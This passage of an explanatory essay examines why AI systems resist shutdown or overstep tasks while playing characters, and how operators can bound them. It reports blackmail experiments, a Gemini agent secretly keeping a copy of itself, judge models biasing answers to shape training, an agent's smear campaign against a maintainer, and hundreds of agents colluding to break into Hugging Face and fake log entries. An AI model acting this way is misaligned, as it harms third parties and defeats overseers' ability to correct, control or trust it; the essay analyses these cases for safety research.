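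The researchers also trained a base model on invented stories in which AIs behave admirably, then gave it ordinary chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail or situations like those in the tests, yet the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. A larger collection that combined such stories with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments on a small model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

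This is the best support so far for the imitation explanation, but other kinds of training also worked, including some without fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 improved greatly after training on conversations in which it advised users about their own ethical dilemmas. Models also improved faster when researchers added tool descriptions to harmful requests in training, even though the tools were of no use there. Training can work without reversing the original cause of a behavior, and good stories may teach a model values that would restrain it whatever that cause was.

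Kutasov and colleagues say they don't know exactly what the stories need to contain. Researchers could train one model on stories about equally admirable people, to see whether the characters need to be AIs, and another on stories in which AIs fight for their lives, to see whether resistance rises.

They also tried to train resistance away directly. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave, in scenarios much like the tests, reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the assistant reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The advice conversations achieved the same with about a tenth as much text. So the model learned much more from seeing a character's reasons for behaving well than from seeing the good behaviour alone.

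### Where newer models stand

The Next Web (2026) reported that, according to Anthropic, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 has scored zero on the agentic misalignment evaluation. That is a great improvement on 96 percent, but the score may not reflect how the models behave in other situations. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. The training data for models developed since the scenario became public may also include descriptions of it.

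Sonnet 4.5 also seems to recognise the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which the model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. This is better evidence than the gap in Claude Opus 4 because the researchers changed the model itself and didn't rely on its statements. It suggests that the improvement is mostly real, but that the 0 percent rate slightly understates the model's tendency to blackmail.

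The same researchers looked for new failures in 14 models from six companies, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had an automated auditor play out simulated deployments and then read the transcripts. Most of what they found had nothing to do with survival. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid its interference in 11 of them. Other models often interfered too, but they told the team, with one exception.

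Gemini's runs don't repeat the pattern in Claude Opus 4. Gemini hid its sabotage in seven of the 12 runs in which it said it suspected an evaluation, and in four of the eight in which it didn't. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that Gemini behaves better when it suspects a test.

In one transcript that did involve a shutdown, Gemini played an independent software agent whose instructions told it to comply gracefully if its operator shut it down. When the operator began the shutdown, Gemini copied its memory files to a public page and asked readers to make copies. When told to take the page down, it removed the visible request but kept a secret copy, writing that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". The instruction to comply was clear and the operator had given it no task that required survival, so neither confusion nor task pursuit explains this well. Acting out a story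 about a self-reliant machine would explain it rather well, and so would a lasting preference. Lynch and colleagues modelled the scenario on a real incident but give no rate for it, and a single transcript can't show how often a model behaves this way.

Their most careful experiment found a lasting preference of another kind. A model had to judge whether an AI in a transcript had obeyed its operator. In all 18 transcripts the AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the right answer was always that it hadn't obeyed. The researchers changed only what the prompt said about the use of the answers:

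| What the prompt said would happen | Wrong answers, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong answers, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Training will discourage the behaviour labelled disobedient | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| Nothing about the effect on training | 27.8% | 18.9% |
| Training will discourage the behaviour labelled obedient | 16.7% | 3.3% |

Nobody had given these models a goal to defend or much of a plot to follow, yet they tended to give whichever answer would preserve the refusals in future models. Some of the reasoning by Claude Opus 4.8 described the future models as versions of itself, but the models protected a way of behaving and showed no concern for whether any particular copy kept running. The researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly, so the low rates they found in other companies' models don't show that those models would be impartial about everything.

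### The lesson of the signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Washoe, a chimpanzee who had learned 132 signs, signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this for the start of real conversation. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, and that much of the signing could have been repeated requests for food until some arrived.

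Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar faults in studies of AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people don't want. They criticise these studies for relying on striking anecdotes, lacking control conditions and having no theory of what would count as evidence. They also object to unwarranted talk of what models want or understand, and note that researchers dispute whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They think the risk is serious enough to deserve better methods.

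Some of this criticism applies to the blackmail experiments. The researchers adjusted the scenario until their models misbehaved, which is uncomfortably like prompting Nim, and they describe the results as deliberate strategic reasoning largely because of what the models wrote. The charge of missing controls is less fair, because they removed each motive in turn and published the blackmail rates. Readers can learn from the difference between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 without deciding what motivated either model.

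How to interpret a result also depends on what the study is for. Hiring an expert locksmith is a good way to find out whether a lock can be picked, but not to estimate the number of burglaries. Summerfield and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system is capable of from what it tends to do. Anthropic's percentages show that models could be led into blackmail and which changes to the scenario prevented it. They are almost no help in estimating how often it would happen in an ordinary office, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use.

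The researchers being criticised accept part of this. The Palisade researcher who agreed about task completion has written that existence proofs are useful but not enough to understand a model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues ran their main agent scenarios 20 times per model and published the transcripts. They warned readers not to rank models by the results, because they had tuned each scenario against particular models, and they want developers to share a fixed set of scenarios that favours no company's models. The DeepMind experiment is perhaps closest to what Terrace did, since it tested a more ordinary explanation for an impressive result.

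### Less dangerous, or only differently preventable?

Of the proposed explanations for resistance to shutdown, the control experiments most weaken the idea of a general drive to survive. The models in the maths experiment did not resist shutdown once they had finished, and GPT-4.1 let Kyle replace it when it had no goal to protect. The behaviour of Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini agent with the secret copy still fits a survival drive, but imitation explains both cases at least as well. Unclear instructions explain much of the maths result but little of the blackmail. Task pursuit explains the behaviour of some models well but not that of others, so looking for a single cause is probably a mistake.

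A threat is no easier for the recipient to live with if the model was acting out a story. As with a payment made in character, the consequences are the same either way. Kyle would have had to explain the same email to his wife whether Alex wanted to live or was only continuing a thriller.

What an operator or developer should do depends on the cause. If Pell resists because he wants to finish the booking, the operator can tell him that handing it to his successor counts as finishing. If he is confused, a sentence about priorities may be enough. If he is imitating fictional machines, the developer can train the model on better characters, and the operator can avoid prompts that cast Pell as a lone hero who never gives up. A lasting preference would be hardest to deal with, because it would be in the model's weights and might survive all these prompt changes.

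Imitation is in one respect more troublesome than task pursuit, because a system that follows a plot may resist when nothing is at stake, as Claude Opus 4 may have done when its successor had the same priorities. If a system resists only to finish its work, the operator can remove the motive by having someone else finish it. People other than the operator can also supply the plot. Pell's operator writes his prompt, but hotels, travellers and strangers write most of his mail, and any of them could send him the first page of a story about a machine that refuses to be switched off.

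## Have AI systems in use gone beyond their tasks because of the characters they played?

Anthropic's researchers invented Kyle, his affair and the company whose email Alex controlled. Outside such simulations, AI systems have declared their love to users, campaigned against a critic and broken into another company's computers. The questions for each case are which limit the system exceeded, whether a character's aim or the assigned task led it to do so, and what evidence supports the answers.

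Characters clearly shaped what some text-only systems wrote. Among systems with tools, the best candidate for one that went beyond its task because of its character is an agent with a combative personality file. It attacked a programmer who had rejected its code, though its operator may have been more involved than they admit. The largest incident, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, seems to have had little to do with characters.

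### A search engine that declared its love

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot version of its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. Its task was to answer questions and help people search the web. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for about two hours and published the transcript. He asked it about its shadow self, the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people hide. The chatbot called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it. It said it loved him and told him he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a garden rake, it gave the advice and then went back to declaring its love.

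The chatbot's behaviour was goal-directed, at least for the length of the conversation, because it returned to the subject of love after discussing the rake. It had also left its task, and its character explains this better than the task does, since searching the web doesn't call for a declaration of love. But Roose had helped create that character by asking for a hidden self.

Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and it soon dealt with Sydney by limiting resources, allowing users five turns per conversation and 50 per day. The limits applied to every character the model might play, and also to people with ordinary requests, such as help buying a rake.

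### Companions and the courts

Bing's designers hadn't asked it to act as a lover, but people use companion services specifically to talk to characters. Character.AI, for example, lets people talk to characters that other users have written. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Her complaint says that over several months he had become attached to a version of Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and that in their last exchange the character asked him to come home to her.

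If the complaint is accurate, the service stayed within its task, which was to play an affectionate companion. That task, like XiaoIce's, had no natural end. The service had no tools, so any effect it had on the world came through the boy reading its messages. The character's plea is an ordinary line in a romance, but a child in distress could take it very differently.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so Conway's order did not find that the character caused the death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, and the claim never went to trial.

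In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion service, five million euros for processing personal data without a proper legal basis and failing to check users' ages. The case provides little evidence of how Replika's characters affected anyone.

Even complete chat logs couldn't show what Setzer would have done if the same model had answered him as a plain assistant. A count of harmed users wouldn't show whether the characters caused the harm either, because people who are already lonely or unwell may be more likely to seek out an AI companion.

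### The agent that would not stand down

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work on a computer with little supervision. The software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog that the agent responded with a link to its own post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib."

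The post was about 1,100 words long. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* describes it as an attempt to damage Shambaugh's reputation and shame him into accepting the code. His reasons for rejecting the code were fairly ordinary. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this job aside for beginners, though writing it up took him longer than doing it himself would have. The maintainers later decided the change wasn't worth making.

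The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator says the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. Afterwards, they told the agent to act more professionally and left it running for six days.

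The operator also released the agent's personality file, a page of plain English that the agent loads at the start of each session. The file describes a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions who should push back when necessary, and includes the line "Don't stand down." It tells the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and says everything else is fair game.

The operator had set so few limits that it is hard to say which ones the agent exceeded. Fixing bugs in other people's software has no end point. The agent kept files between sessions, and nothing in the operator's account suggests a limit on how long it could run. It worked on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not the strangers it wrote about. Blogging was part of its job. The attack went well beyond fixing bugs, and most people would say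 that it broke the rule about not being an asshole. But a sentence in a personality file is a weak limit on an agent's effects when the agent can publish anything.

People then spread those effects. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is his impression of comments about himself, not based on a count. He also found that the news site Ars Technica had covered the story using quotations he never wrote, and the site later admitted that an AI had fabricated them.

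### Who decided on the attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

Much of his evidence bears on the last possibility. The agent's original submission, its attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and long posts followed each other too quickly for a person to have researched them. The posts have the usual marks of AI writing, while the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a different kind of apostrophe. This suggests that software wrote the attack. It doesn't show whose idea the attack was, because an operator could have prompted all of it with one short message.

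The evidence against such a message is thinner. The agent commented on GitHub, the site where the project keeps its code, that it received corrective guidance only after the incident. It attacked nobody else, and it apologised, which somebody out to cause trouble probably wouldn't have wanted. The rest of the evidence comes from an anonymous person with an obvious reason to play down their part. The only records available are of what the agent did in public. Somebody also created a cryptocurrency in the agent's name within an hour or two of the story spreading, although Shambaugh thinks it was more likely to have been unrelated opportunists.

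If the agent did act alone, its task explains the attack rather poorly. The operator had asked for bug fixes in scientific software generally, so after one rejection the agent could have moved on to another project with almost no loss. A campaign against one maintainer makes more sense for a character who thinks he is a programming god and must not back down. The instruction to blog gave that character a place to carry out the campaign.

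An agent with a much milder character might have done the same. Shambaugh points out that OpenClaw's default file already includes instructions to have opinions and be resourceful, and he can imagine those alone leading to an indignant post. The operator also didn't use any of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues found that a character's description often changes little about what a model chooses, so the personality file may not explain everything the agent did.

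404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports a roughly comparable case, in which an agent named Tom wrote several blog posts complaining about the Wikipedia editors who had banned it. It objected that they had questioned whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own subjects. Tom and Rathbun both had a blog, and both had offered work to a community of volunteers and met a rejection that had to do with their being AI. Perhaps that situation is enough to produce a grievance, whatever the agent's personality. We can't tell without Tom's instructions, and complaining about a ban is much milder than attacking a named person.

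The file's history is also uncertain. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" and the line about championing free speech were added. Shambaugh suspects that the operator supplied several lines and the agent added or changed others. The operator said the agent had spent time early on at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. If the agent wrote either line itself, this would be a real example of a saved aim outlasting the session it arose in, as could have happened in *MICROVERSE*. The file also includes an instruction to tell the user about any change. Either the agent didn't do so, or the operator wasn't paying attention, or the operator wrote the lines and has forgotten or would rather not say.

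### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody seems to have given the agents in the Hugging Face incident a personality. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI's offices for six days in total to find out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it could remove non-public information from the report.

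METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program using one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken into through the specified flaw, so many agents were unintentionally given an impossible task.

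OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them separate. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all shared. One of them left a request for help there on 8 July. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the store, and about 700 had joined the attack.

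The attack grew out of a misunderstanding. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would check each run's record and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist. They broke into Hugging Face largely because they hoped to find out how the supposed scorer worked.

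METR had an AI system look for the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
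| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30. METR didn't have time to check these labels in detail, but they fit the rest of its account.

The agents exceeded the limit on their task by abandoning the specified flaw, the limit on resources by using other people's login details and computers, and the limit on effects by reaching private data at a company that had no part in the test. They often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One agent noted that its user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

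### Were the agents playing a part?

The agents had names, but these were mostly labels that other agents used to address replies. PHASEONE10841, which started the message board, took its name from its target program. It later handed its notes to a new agent with the same task, PHASEONE[big] (METR's report masks part of the name), which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Other agents acted as recruiters or owners of particular projects.

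Someone who favours the persona selection model might say that these roles were characters after all, because a model among hundreds of busy hackers may continue the text as another member of the gang would. Some of the agents' reasoning reads this way. Agents expressed great excitement when they discovered the board, and often took on part of the work without much thought about whether it would help with their own task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined in.

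But agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found other agents, so the impossible task better explains how this behavior began. The gang may explain how it grew. A researcher at OpenAI also told METR that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Their cooperation would then be a habit from training rather than a character's goal or an assigned one.

The agents' willingness to sacrifice themselves is harder to explain simply. Some experiments with the scoring system were likely to ruin the run of whichever agent tried them, so recruiters looked for volunteers, preferably ones with little computing budget left. One agent with a lot left hesitated, but after pressure from the others it concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another reasoned that it should "obey collective". A general drive to keep running should have made them refuse. So should a simple drive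 to finish their own tasks, except that many of these agents had already seen their flag, expected the scorer to fail them for it, and thought they had little to lose.

Some agents showed scruples during the attack. One recognised it as malicious and stayed out of it. Another proposed to the board that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea when a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person to get past security. They discussed this during a break-in, using a computer they had also broken into. In its search, METR found at most six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, and none that tried.

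To separate the influence of the group from that of the task, OpenAI could give the same impossible task to agents that are really alone, let each one find working login details for another company, and count how many use them. It could then repeat the test with a message board on which the other agents refuse to cheat. If agents play whatever part the agents around them suggest, they should mostly behave better on the honest board. Both tests would have to use the same model throughout. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and that trait may have mattered more than either the task or the group.

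The records are unusually rich, since METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. But most of the transcripts were far too long for people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and copies of that model made up the other 5 percent or so of the attackers. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied. The agents had also learned to fake entries in their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain such entries. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, but a skilful one would be harder to find.

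### Characters as a means to a task

The UK AI Security Institute reported on 122 test runs from July 2026. Characters did appear in the worst case, but as invented identities that the agent used to put pressure on a software maintainer.

This case resembles Rathbun's only on the surface. Rathbun's personality came before its quarrel and may have caused it, so a milder personality file might have prevented the quarrel. The agent in the institute's test started with a task and invented people to help with it, much as Pell invented an offer from a rival hotel. A milder personality file would be less likely to help here, because the pressure came from the task, and an agent that couldn't invent people might have tried to pressure the maintainer in its own name.

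The invented people might well be worse for the maintainer than one angry agent, because several apparent strangers who all want the same thing look like public opinion. Rathbun's website made clear that it was an AI, so Shambaugh could weigh its complaints accordingly.

### Which cases come to light

We know about Rathbun because it attacked someone who writes well and had the patience to investigate. An agent that accepts a rejection and moves on to the next bug doesn't make the news. Nobody has counted the OpenClaw agents that maintainers turned away in February 2026, so we can't tell from one attack whether such behaviour is common or extremely rare. Lawsuits are an even more selective source, because families sue after a death and their lawyers choose which messages to quote.

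The share of agents that attacked in the Hugging Face case depends on which agents are counted. About 700 did, which is most of the 1,200 on the message board but only a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Neither share is a rate for AI systems in ordinary use. Although the company that the agents broke into was real, they were taking part in a hacking test, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block such activity in GPT-5.6 Sol.

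Still, the Bing case showed that a character can lead a service away from its task, and the July break-in showed that agents can go far beyond their permissions without being assigned a character. The Rathbun case would show that a personality file can lead an agent to target a stranger, but only if the agent acted alone and the file made the difference. Shambaugh gives the first condition a probability of 75 percent. If we assume a 50 percent chance for the second, purely as an illustration, the probability of both is 0.75 × 0.5, or a little under 40 percent.

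An experiment could replace the invented number with a measured one. Researchers could recreate the rejection in a sealed copy of GitHub and run the agent 100 times with its own personality file, 100 times with OpenClaw's default file and 100 times with no file. If the agent attacked far more often with its own file, that would suggest the character was responsible. Similar numbers of attacks in all three sets would point to the model or the situation instead. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, so the researchers would first need to find out which model wrote the post.

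METR has proposed that investigators should also trace misbehaviour to the training that encouraged it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months. METR's six days at OpenAI did not cover this question. Until someone answers it, we can't say whether the July agents helped one another so eagerly because of the group they were in or would do so in any group.

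## Can the surrounding software keep a character-playing service within bounds?

Software can stop a run at a fixed time and block payments above a fixed sum, whatever the character's goal. It is much worse at predicting how a permitted email will affect its reader, or at detecting when many harmless actions add up to a harmful project. So it can bound a service fairly well if the operator can list the actions the service needs and undo most of them, but it does poorly when the service consists of talking to people.

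Drexler's approach is to stop looking for a model that behaves well everywhere and to give an imperfect one narrow roles.

### An impresario, a treasurer and a committee

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* divides a large undertaking among several roles. Some systems propose plans and others criticise them. People use the proposals and criticisms to choose a plan, and further systems carry it out in small steps, on a schedule and within a budget. Drexler has in mind projects like building a factory or developing a drug, but a village festival is a simpler example.

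Suppose a village committee has 8,000 euros for a weekend of music. It uses a service whose model plays Orsola, an impresario who thinks every event should be bigger.

1. The software gives the model a map of the village, a price list of bands and contractors, and last year's accounts. The model can't search the web or read the committee's mail.
2. Playing Orsola, the model writes five programmes. The run ends, and the software keeps the programmes and nothing else.
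3. In a new context, the same model plays a stingy treasurer and criticises each programme.
4. The committee picks one, strikes out the fireworks and approves the rest.
5. One program sends booking requests to names on the price list and can write to nobody else. Another makes payments of up to 200 euros each.
6. After each round of replies, the committee continues, revises the plan or stops.

Each run is a separate task with specified inputs and a short list of possible actions. Orsola starts afresh every time and never holds the card, and her programmes have no effect until the committee adopts one.

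Drexler stresses that he is describing roles and relationships, and that one highly capable model could fill all the roles. In *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, he writes that the systems that act should have scopes "bounded in authority and resources, not capability". For fast, narrow jobs such as driving, he sees no need to divide the work.

He also remarks that proposing a long-term plan can itself be a short task. If the committee asked for a ten-year plan to make the festival the largest in the country, the model might write it in a minute, and the run would end as usual with one file changed. Orsola's ambition would span a decade, but the ten years would be a problem only for whatever carries out the plan.

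### Why an unreliable model might be good enough

Drexler doesn't assume that the model is well behaved. In 2023 he called language models "worst-case" in how easily people can draw dangerous goals out of them, partly because their training text includes stories about hostile machines. But he traced the vulnerability of chatbots like Sydney to the way companies used them, since a public chatbot has to handle anything anyone types. A model that reads only a map, a price list and some accounts receives far fewer prompts that could make it adopt a different character. Its developer also has the much easier job of ensuring acceptable behaviour only in that role.

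The other part of his argument is that no single output should matter much. Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose one programme in 20 contains something harmful, the treasurer catches nine in ten of those, and the committee catches half of the ones he misses. The share that gets through is

0.05 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0025,

or one programme in 400. But this assumes that the treasurer's blind spots have nothing to do with Orsola's. If the same model plays both, and the treasurer overlooks everything that she was inclined to include, the share rises to 0.05 × 0.5, or one in 40.

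Drexler responds to the worry that the systems might collude by arguing that adding actors makes collusion harder, and that deliberately varied AI systems would almost certainly fail to work together against people. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't refute him, because nearly all the attackers there were copies of one model and they could write to each other. But his design allows operators to fill every role with the same model, and the break-in is a warning to those who do so because it is cheapest.

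A shared habit could do the same damage as collusion. A critic with the same training as the proposer may be lenient about the very faults it is meant to catch. For example, the Claude models that Lynch and colleagues tested as judges tended to protect refusals they favoured.

### Which limits a character can talk its way past

An operator has six main limits to work with:

| Limit | Who enforces it | Can the character's text change it? | What it leaves unbounded |
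|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the character | Only the model, by following them | Yes, because later text can outweigh them | Anything the model does when it ignores them |
| End of the context | The surrounding software | No, unless the model can start new runs | Messages already sent, and traces that a later run can find |
| Memory | The software that saves and loads notes | Yes, if the notes are the character's own writing | Aims that carry over from run to run |
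| Spending | The bank or payment program | No, though the character can ask someone else to pay | Harm that costs little, and the total over many runs |
| Permissions | The software and the outside services that check logins | Not directly, though the character can combine permitted actions | Whatever the permitted actions can do, including lies in a permitted email |
| Human approval | The person who approves | Often, because the character writes the case for approval | Harm that the person doesn't notice |

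A spending limit compares two numbers, so nothing in Orsola's prose affects it. Instructions are the opposite, because they work only through the text the model writes. Memory and approval fall between the two, because something outside the character enforces the limit but relies on what the character wrote.

Where a rule is kept therefore matters more than how firmly it is worded. "Never spend more than 200 euros" is a real limit if it is in the payment program's settings, but only an instruction if it is in a personality file that the agent can edit, like the one MJ Rathbun had.

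The end of the context is a weaker limit than it appears. Drexler once posed a pointed hypothetical about a company whose system reads the internet and whose users post its outputs online, where later runs can read them. This gives the system a memory that nobody designed. The agents in the July break-in found a similar memory in the software store they shared. To prevent this, the operator has to control what each new run reads as well as what each old run saves, so Drexler's designated inputs provide much of the protection that people tend to credit to the short context.

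### How much a person's approval adds

In Drexler's design, people make the choices. One reader of *The Open Agency Model* estimated how much information those choices convey about their wishes. Choosing one of *N* proposals supplies at most log₂ *N* bits, so the committee's choice among five programmes supplies about 2.3 bits. Even if people could read four billion proposals, their choice would supply about 32 bits, or four bytes, whereas a proposal for an advanced task would run to thousands of bytes. The reader suggested having people compare two proposals at a time and using each answer to shape the next pair, so that the information accumulates.

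The arithmetic is right, but it understates the power of approval. The committee has already put many of its wishes into the prompt, and a single bit matters a lot if it is a "no" to the one plan that would have ruined somebody. However, the model settles every detail that the committee doesn't check. For example, choosing among Orsola's five programmes won't save the village's old walnut tree if all five put the stage where it stands.

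A persuasive character can also influence the choice itself. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI system moved people's opinions more than elite debaters did, and Orsola writes the proposals that the committee reads. Drexler suggests training an adviser on how well its advice would turn out if people took it, and leaving out of the score whether they took it. In symbols, training would reward

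E[result | people accept the advice]

and would ignore P(people accept the advice). This removes one reason for the adviser to manipulate people. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for bad reasons, and in *The Resource Frame* he says that his main worry is AI that becomes very good at pleasing people, with disastrous results.

Approving a companion's or language partner's messages in advance is hardly possible. Kemal's plea for five more minutes affects the learner as soon as she reads it, and she is the only person there to review it. These services are also the public, answer-anything chatbots whose use Drexler blames for much of the trouble. His design helps least with services that sell characters for their own sake, so their operators depend more on limits inside the model.

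### Holding a model to its assistant character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured a direction between the assistant and other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In two of them, they used such a limit along this direction to keep the model from leaving its default character.

They had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant, with five different prompts per role. They averaged the model's internal activity over the answers for each role, and did the same for its ordinary answers as the assistant. The axis is the assistant's average minus the average of all the roles the model fully played. A reply's position along the axis shows how much the model is behaving like the assistant.

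Their method, activation capping, sets a floor. If *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ is the floor, the software replaces *h* with

*h* + max(τ − *h*·*v*, 0) × *v*.

For example, a floor of 5 would raise a position of 3 to 5 and leave a position of 7 unchanged. Lu and colleagues set the floor close to the assistant's average position and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

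Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence didn't get worse, and a few rose slightly.

That is a good result for such a simple change, but a 60 percent cut still leaves harmful answers to more than a quarter of the prompts. Without capping, prompts of this kind drew harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model.

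#### What makes a model drift

Lu and colleagues also looked at how models leave the assistant character when nobody is trying to make them. They had AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant when users wanted help with coding or writing, but drifted away in emotional conversations and when asked about their own nature. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply moved from the previous one.

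Requests for bounded tasks were among the messages that kept a model closest to the assistant character. So besides limiting what the model can do, Drexler's narrow tasks may also keep it in its best-behaved character, a benefit he didn't claim. The same finding suggests that companion services are at greater risk, because their users often write the kind of message that causes drift.

A simulated user in distress told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama eventually endorsed the idea. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model's replies acknowledged the distress and suggested talking to other people. This is one of a handful of case studies, but it resembles what Megan Garcia's complaint describes. Neither a spending limit nor a list of permissions would have changed Llama's response.

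#### What capping costs

The main drawback of capping for a service that plays characters is that it interferes with playing them. Requests for a particular voice in creative writing were among the messages that caused drift, so the floor would act on the very replies in which Kemal was most like himself. None of the four tests of ability measured acting. There is some sign that a character can survive capping, since a capped Qwen was still willing to play a broker of illegal stock tips, although it refused the unethical requests or steered them toward legal alternatives. That behavior could be acceptable to the carpet school, but it might not be to a novelist who needed a convincing villain.

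The axis also measures how far a character is from the assistant, not how good it is. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, so a floor on the axis treats them alike, even though the demon gave harmful answers more often.

Capping also has practical limits. Only someone with access to a model's internals can apply it, so an operator who rents a model has to rely on its developer to do so. The three models tested were not among the most capable, and none reasoned before answering. Lu and colleagues describe using capping in real products as an open challenge. They tested what the models wrote, so we don't know whether capping would reduce harmful tool calls. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that floors set in English don't transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in some language already lie below the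 English floor, capping will alter them even when nothing is wrong. A language school would have to set the floor again for every language it teaches.

### Memory is easy to add

A developer can give a model memory with a few lines of code, and Drexler grants that this readily breaks the limits he relies on. He also thinks some tasks need memory. His example is an engineering system that adds reusable designs to a library, one bounded task at a time. *The Resource Frame* argues more generally that knowledge can persist from run to run without a lasting self that wants to preserve itself. To keep such memory safe, Drexler wants the stored information to be readable and to describe things and processes, so people can check where it came from and how the system uses it.

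However, knowledge and aims are hard to separate in a character's notes. "The second band often arrives late" is useful to anyone who runs a festival. "The mayor gives in if you mention the next village" is also a fact, but it is useful only to someone trying to persuade the mayor. A person checking the notes would have to notice the difference, and many operators don't read them at all.

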